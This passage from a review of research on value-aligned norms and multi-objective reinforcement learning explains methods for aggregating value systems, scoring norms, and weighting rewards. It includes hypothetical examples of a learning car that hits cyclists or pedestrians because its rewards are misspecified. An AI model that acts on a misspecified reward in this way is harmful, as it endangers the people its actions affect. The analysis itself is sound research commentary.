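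They also propose a different goal, minimal decision divergence, which means choosing the value system that leads to decisions closest to those of people's own value systems. This seems a better test for cases like the Dutch one, where compromises with small distances gave no guidance on what to do. They had not yet developed a method for it. For governments that can't afford detailed surveys, they suggest discussion among citizens, although it is slow, depends on who turns up and can push groups towards conformity or extremes.

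*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) lets separate groups form, each with its own agreement, instead of seeking a single compromise. Each person states a value system and how far they are willing to move from it. A software agent acting for each person connects with others whose value systems are within both sides' limits. In each round, the agents move towards their neighbours while a pull towards their own starting point holds them back, and they drop any neighbour that is now too far away. The pull is stronger on values that matter more to the person. The method penalises the same change in a judgement about three times as heavily for someone who gives the value a weight of 0.6 as for someone who gives it 0.3.

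They tested this on 876 participants from the same Dutch consultation. The strictest limits produced 45 groups, many with only one member, and looser ones produced 8, 3 and 1. The researchers preferred the version with 8. Becoming a major energy supplier for the Netherlands was one group's favourite option and another's least favourite, a conflict that a single compromise would have hidden. The European survey, this time with 36 countries, produced 11, 2 or 1 groups. In the two-group version, one group contained mostly Western countries and the other mostly Eastern ones, along with Italy and Portugal. The paper attributes the more favourable opinions of divorce and adoption to the more religious group, but the 2022 country figures show the opposite, so the labels are probably swapped.

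Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people ended up much closer to their group's agreement than to the compromises from ℓp-regression. Some of that improvement is automatic, because smaller groups of similar people are easier to satisfy, and a group of one agrees perfectly. The comparison also uses the measure of satisfaction that the new method was built to maximise. The researchers calculated the limits used in the tests from the distances between participants, so the tests don't show how far real people would be willing to move. Every agent could also contact every other, which left the privacy benefits of a decentralised system untested.

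Other researchers are moving in the same direction, including Billhardt (2026), who co-developed a method for learning a society's value systems by clustering. Having several agreements is most useful when groups can live under different rules. For example, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different energy policies for different parts of the municipality. A decision that binds everyone still needs a single answer. In 2024, Lera-Leri and colleagues planned to find a consensus within each community and then combine the results across communities. Combining them would again require someone to choose p.

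## Choosing rules and training agents to fit moral values

A city that has settled on a single value system, through aggregation or otherwise, could use it to choose its rules or to design the rewards from which software agents learn to behave. Bistaffa has co-written a paper on each use.

### Scoring a norm

In 2017, López-Sánchez and colleagues asked which norms a society should adopt, considering only how the norms relate to each other and what each costs to introduce. In 2018, they and Serramia added moral values as a reason to prefer some norms over others. But their value systems didn't connect values to actions, so they had no principled way to calculate how far a norm promotes a value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) provides one. Its eight authors include Bistaffa, the philosopher Paula Boddington and the Oxford computer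 scientist Michael Wooldridge.

A norm in this paper has three parts: a condition, an action, and a word that obliges, permits or prohibits the action. As in the work on aggregation, each value scores both doing the action (d) and not doing it (n), but here the two scores can't both be positive or both be negative. How far a norm promotes a value then depends on the type of norm:

- Obliging the action: (d − n) / 2
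- Prohibiting it: (n − d) / 2
- Permitting it: ε × (d − n) / 2

The decision-maker chooses ε, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a permission counts compared with an obligation.

More important values also need to count for more. Serramia and colleagues suggest giving the lowest-ranked value a relevance of 1 and each higher rank one more than the sum of all lower ranks, which produces the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8. A norm's alignment score is the sum, over all values, of how much it promotes each value multiplied by that value's relevance. The score of a set of norms is the sum of the scores of its norms.

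In an invented example, a city ranks clean air (relevance 2) above convenience (relevance 1) and sets ε at 0.5. It is considering three norms:

| Candidate norm | Clean air (d, n) | Convenience (d, n) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit shared cars in the bus lane | 0.6, −0.2 | 0.8, −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Prohibit all cars in the bus lane | −0.5, 0.5 | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Oblige drivers to switch off parked engines | 0.6, −0.6 | −0.2, 0 | 1.1 |

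The permission promotes clean air by 0.5 × 0.8 / 2 = 0.2 and convenience by 0.5 × 1.2 / 2 = 0.3, so its score is 2 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. All three norms together would score 2.6, but the two bus-lane norms contradict each other. The best allowed set is the ban plus the engine rule, which scores 1.9. Replacing the ban with the permission for shared cars would lower the score to 1.8.

With three norms, anyone can check every combination by hand. For longer lists, Serramia and colleagues turn the choice into a binary integer program, in which each norm has a variable equal to 1 if the city adopts it and 0 if not. The program maximises the total score, but the variables of two incompatible norms can't add up to more than 1. The same constraint applies when one norm covers another, which keeps redundant rules out. Standard commercial software can solve such programs.

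The choice of ε can change the outcome. If the city sets it at 1 instead of 0.5, the permission's score doubles to 1.4 and shared cars get the bus lane. The switch happens at about 0.57, and the city's values don't determine whether ε should be above or below that number.

The formula also handles good but optional actions poorly. Serramia and colleagues cite a traditional view in ethics that obliging an action promotes a value if the action is good to do and bad to skip, while permitting it only requires that the action is good to do. Under their formula, however, obliging an action with a positive score always promotes the value more than permitting it does, unless ε is 1, when the two are equal. With the earlier scores for charity (0.8 for giving, −0.1 for not giving), obliging everyone to give promotes generosity by 0.45, and permitting it does so by half as much if ε is 0.5. Whoever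 draws up the list of candidates therefore has to leave out unreasonable obligations.

### Adoption and divorce in three countries

Serramia and colleagues tested the method on Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic, using data from the 2017 European Values Study. The two values, religion and permissiveness, and the two actions were the same as in the work on aggregation. The candidate rules were to permit or prohibit adoption by homosexual couples, and to permit or prohibit divorce when it is justified. As before, the judgements for religion were the average opinions of religious respondents, and those for permissiveness were the average opinions of everyone else. Each value's relevance was its group's share of respondents.

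| | Sweden | Albania | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Adoption, judged by religion | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Adoption, judged by permissiveness | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Divorce, judged by religion | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, judged by permissiveness | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Score for permitting adoption | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
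| Score for permitting divorce | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |

With ε at 1, prohibiting an action has the opposite score to permitting it. The method therefore recommends permitting both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. The researchers conclude that a value system needs judgements as well as a ranking. Sweden and the Czech Republic both rank permissiveness first, but religious Swedes approve of adoption by homosexual couples, while religious Czechs slightly disapprove. Religious Swedes also view both actions more favourably than non-religious Albanians do.

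But the values have very little effect on the recommendations in this case. Multiplying each group's average opinion by its share of the population and adding the results gives the average opinion of the whole population. So, apart from rounding and missing answers, each score is the average survey answer on a scale from −1 to 1, and that average would lead to the same recommendations without any mention of religion or permissiveness. A better test would have been a case in which a value's relevance differed from the size of the group that holds it.

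The step from opinions to laws is also doubtful, because people can disapprove of something without wanting to ban it. Respondents could answer that divorce is always justifiable, never justifiable, or something in between. A low average suggests that Albanians think few divorces are justified, which is not a reason to prohibit the justified ones.

The researchers left out norms obliging people to adopt or divorce because such norms didn't seem reasonable at first sight. This was sensible, but it was their own judgement, not a result of the method. With ε at 1, obliging Swedes to divorce when divorce is justified would have scored 0.70, the same as permitting it.

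Serramia and colleagues present the case only as an illustration, and say that the general method would still work if its assumptions changed. They acknowledge that the approach is utilitarian, since it only adds up promotions and demotions. They also acknowledge that someone has to supply the candidate norms and the value system, and suggest value inference and aggregation as ways to obtain the value system. If norms emerge from a community rather than a designer, the method can only measure how well they fit the values.

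### Making ethical behaviour pay

Norms help only if agents follow them. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead changes what an agent gains from its actions. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually finds a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that collects as much reward as possible. If a car's only reward is for arriving quickly, it may learn to drive into pedestrians in its way. The researchers add a separate reward for each moral value and calculate how much weight these rewards need for the most ethical policy to also be the most rewarding.

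Five of the eight authors had published an earlier version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (2023), at a workshop before Bistaffa joined them. It contains the algorithm, a proof and experiments.

Suppose a fast policy scores 10 on the car's task and −2 on ethics, while a careful policy scores 7 and 0. If the ethical reward has weight w, the fast policy is worth 10 − 2w and the careful one is worth 7. The careful policy is worth more when w is greater than 1.5, which is the fast policy's gain on the task (3) divided by its loss on ethics (2). The proof in the 2023 paper takes the largest such ratio over all less ethical policies and all starting situations, and sets the weight slightly above it.

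When there are several values, the researchers first have to define the most ethical policy. They use a lexicographic order, in which the best policy is the one that scores highest on the most important value, and the second value matters only to break ties. The agent's own goal counts as a value called achievement, which can't rank first but may rank above some of the moral values.

The algorithm has three steps:

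1. It computes the set of policies that would be best under some combination of positive weights. This set is part of what mathematicians call the convex hull.
2. It sorts these policies lexicographically and takes the first as the ethical policy.
3. It uses linear programming to find weights that make the ethical policy beat every other policy in the set by a small margin. The weight of the agent's own goal stays at 1, and the program keeps the ethical policy's total reward as low as possible, because the researchers assume that incentives cost the designer money.

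The agent then learns from a single reward, the weighted sum.

The method is for designers who control the environment but not the agents in it. The designer already has the ethical policy by step 2, but the agents must still learn it because the designer cannot program them to follow it. Mayoral-Macau (2025) describes the aim as creating environments in which agents learn to behave ethically whichever learning algorithm they use.

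### What the proof guarantees

By the theorem, for every environment with a finite number of states and every ranking of the values, there are positive weights under which every policy that maximises the weighted reward is ethical. A state is one complete description of the situation. The researchers assume that policies are stationary, meaning that the agent's choice depends only on the current state.

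The theorem is about the best policies and doesn't show that an agent will find one. For small problems, simple methods such as Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate for every action in every state, reach an optimal policy if the agent tries each action in each state often enough. Larger systems replace the table with a neural network and generally lose that assurance. The title's wording changed from "guaranteeing" alignment in 2023 to "provably incentivising" it in 2026, which fits the result better because the weights give the agent an incentive but don't ensure that it learns an optimal policy.

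The algorithm also needs an accurate model of the environment, including the probability of each possible outcome of every action. It takes the rewards as given, but learned behaviour can go wrong when designers specify rewards badly, as Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. If the safety reward in the car example covered pedestrians but not cyclists, the car could hit cyclists even though the proof would still hold.

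### A car on a grid

In the main 2023 experiment, a car crosses a small grid of streets at a speed of 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. Two pedestrians walk around the map and decide at random which way to cross. The car earns 14 points on achievement for reaching its destination and loses one for each step before that. It loses 10 points on safety if it runs into a pedestrian and 10 on comfort if it drives over a bumpy area. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement third.

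The algorithm found 14 policies that were best under some set of weights. The policy that maximised achievement scored 10 on it, but −20 and −7.5 on the two moral values. The ethical policy scored 6 on achievement and 0 on both moral values, so the car always arrived without hitting anyone or crossing a bump. Avoiding all harm lowered its achievement score by 4 points, the equivalent of four extra steps. A Q-learning agent trained on the weighted reward converged to the ethical policy's scores. The 2026 paper adds that the car's behaviour changes with the order of the values.

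The weights were 1 for achievement and 0.75 and 0.55 for the two moral values, though the 2023 paper is inconsistent about which of the two moral weights belongs to safety. Either way, hitting a pedestrian loses the car at most 7.5 points, and driving over two bumpy areas loses it at least 11. The car can avoid both on the original map. If roadworks forced it to choose between them, a car that maximised this reward would, other things being equal, hit the pedestrian, even though safety ranks first. The weights make a particular policy score highest on one map, but they don't carry the ranking of the values over to a new one. Running the algorithm again would correct the weights if the designer knew about the roadworks.

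The lexicographic order causes a different problem because it lets no gain in achievement make up for any loss of safety. Every trip on a real road carries some risk, so if the car is even slightly safer parked, the ethical policy under this definition is never to set off. The problem does not arise in the grid because a perfectly safe trip exists there.

*Encoding Ethics* avoids this problem by letting a large gain on a minor value outweigh a small loss on a major one. The two papers' methods can therefore recommend different rules for the same ranking of values. In one example from *Encoding Ethics*, people find rubbish in the street, and civility ranks above timeliness. Obliging them to clean up all of it promotes civility by 0.5 but demotes timeliness by 1, for a score of 0. Obliging them to clean up only what is in their way promotes civility by 0.4 and demotes timeliness by 0.5, for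 a score of 0.3, so Serramia and colleagues recommend the narrower rule. A lexicographic order would choose the broader rule because it promotes civility more. Anyone who uses both methods would need to decide whether a more important value should get more weight or always take priority.

### The cost of more values

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used WalkRoom, an artificial environment with one dimension for each value, to see how the computing time grows. Each move along a dimension carries a penalty for that value, and the agent has to find the goal with the lowest penalties on the values that matter most. With seven cells along each dimension, the algorithm took 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, almost 12 minutes for six and 4.8 hours for seven. Of the 64 combinations of size and number of values they tried, half took 10 seconds or less and 13 took more than ten hours.

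The first step takes nearly all of this time. The other two took a few thousandths of a second each, even with seven values. The first step doesn't depend on how the values are ranked, so a designer who has done it once can compute the weights for a different ranking almost immediately. A society that hasn't agreed on a ranking could therefore compare the behaviour each proposed ranking leads to before choosing one. The researchers acknowledge that guarantees take a lot of computation and call for faster ways to compute the convex hull.

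Later papers relax some of the conditions. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) deals with several agents that learn at the same time, but with only one moral value. Bistaffa isn't an author, but his former doctoral supervisor, Alessandro Farinelli, is. IIIA-CSIC's *Ethics* publication list also includes a 2025 workshop paper on designing safe environments with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) proposes using multi-objective reinforcement learning both to design an organisation's protocols and to train its members to respect its values.

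### Learning values from behaviour

All of these methods still need someone to supply the judgements and rewards. Surveys can provide some of them, but they take a lot of human work, and their questions rarely match exactly what the method needs. Research from 2026 tries to learn the judgements and rewards from people's behaviour and preferences instead.

Learning people's values takes two stages. The first is to learn what each value means in practice. People compare pairs of behaviours, such as two car journeys, and pick the one that better respects safety or comfort. An algorithm then looks for a reward that agrees with their choices. The second stage is to learn how much each person cares about each value. The algorithm can do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain what someone did. If a driver regularly takes a longer route to avoid bumps,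 they probably care more about comfort than speed. A related method learns one shared meaning for each value but sorts people into groups with different value systems.

The results so far come from simulations. The approach also faces an older objection from some of Bistaffa's own co-authors. In an earlier paper on designing ethical environments, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues argued that an agent that learns from human behaviour may pick up people's habits without becoming ethical. If most drivers speed, an agent that watches them could conclude that safety doesn't matter much. Asking people to compare behaviours avoids part of this problem, because someone who speeds can still recognise which of two journeys was safer. It doesn't help with the second stage, which infers how much people care about safety from how they actually drive.

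### The distance from language-model agents

These experiments are all much simpler than the tasks given to today's language-model agents. The car has a few possible moves and always receives the exact positions of itself and the pedestrians. A language-model agent that books travel or writes software acts through text and outside tools, and nobody can list all the situations it might meet or give the probability of each outcome. The algorithm needs that list before it can start. Even WalkRoom took almost five hours with about 820,000 states, far fewer than a language-model agent could meet.

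Language models also acquire their values differently from the car. The car starts with no values and learns from a reward that its designers built from separate parts, so they can see how each part affects the result. A language model has already learned a great deal from its training data before developers adjust it. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, argue that aligning such a model with one value, whether by prompting or further training, can shift its other values, and they propose a way to measure these side effects. The car's designers could compare the ethical policy with all 13 alternatives, but a language model's developers can only test a sample of what it might do.
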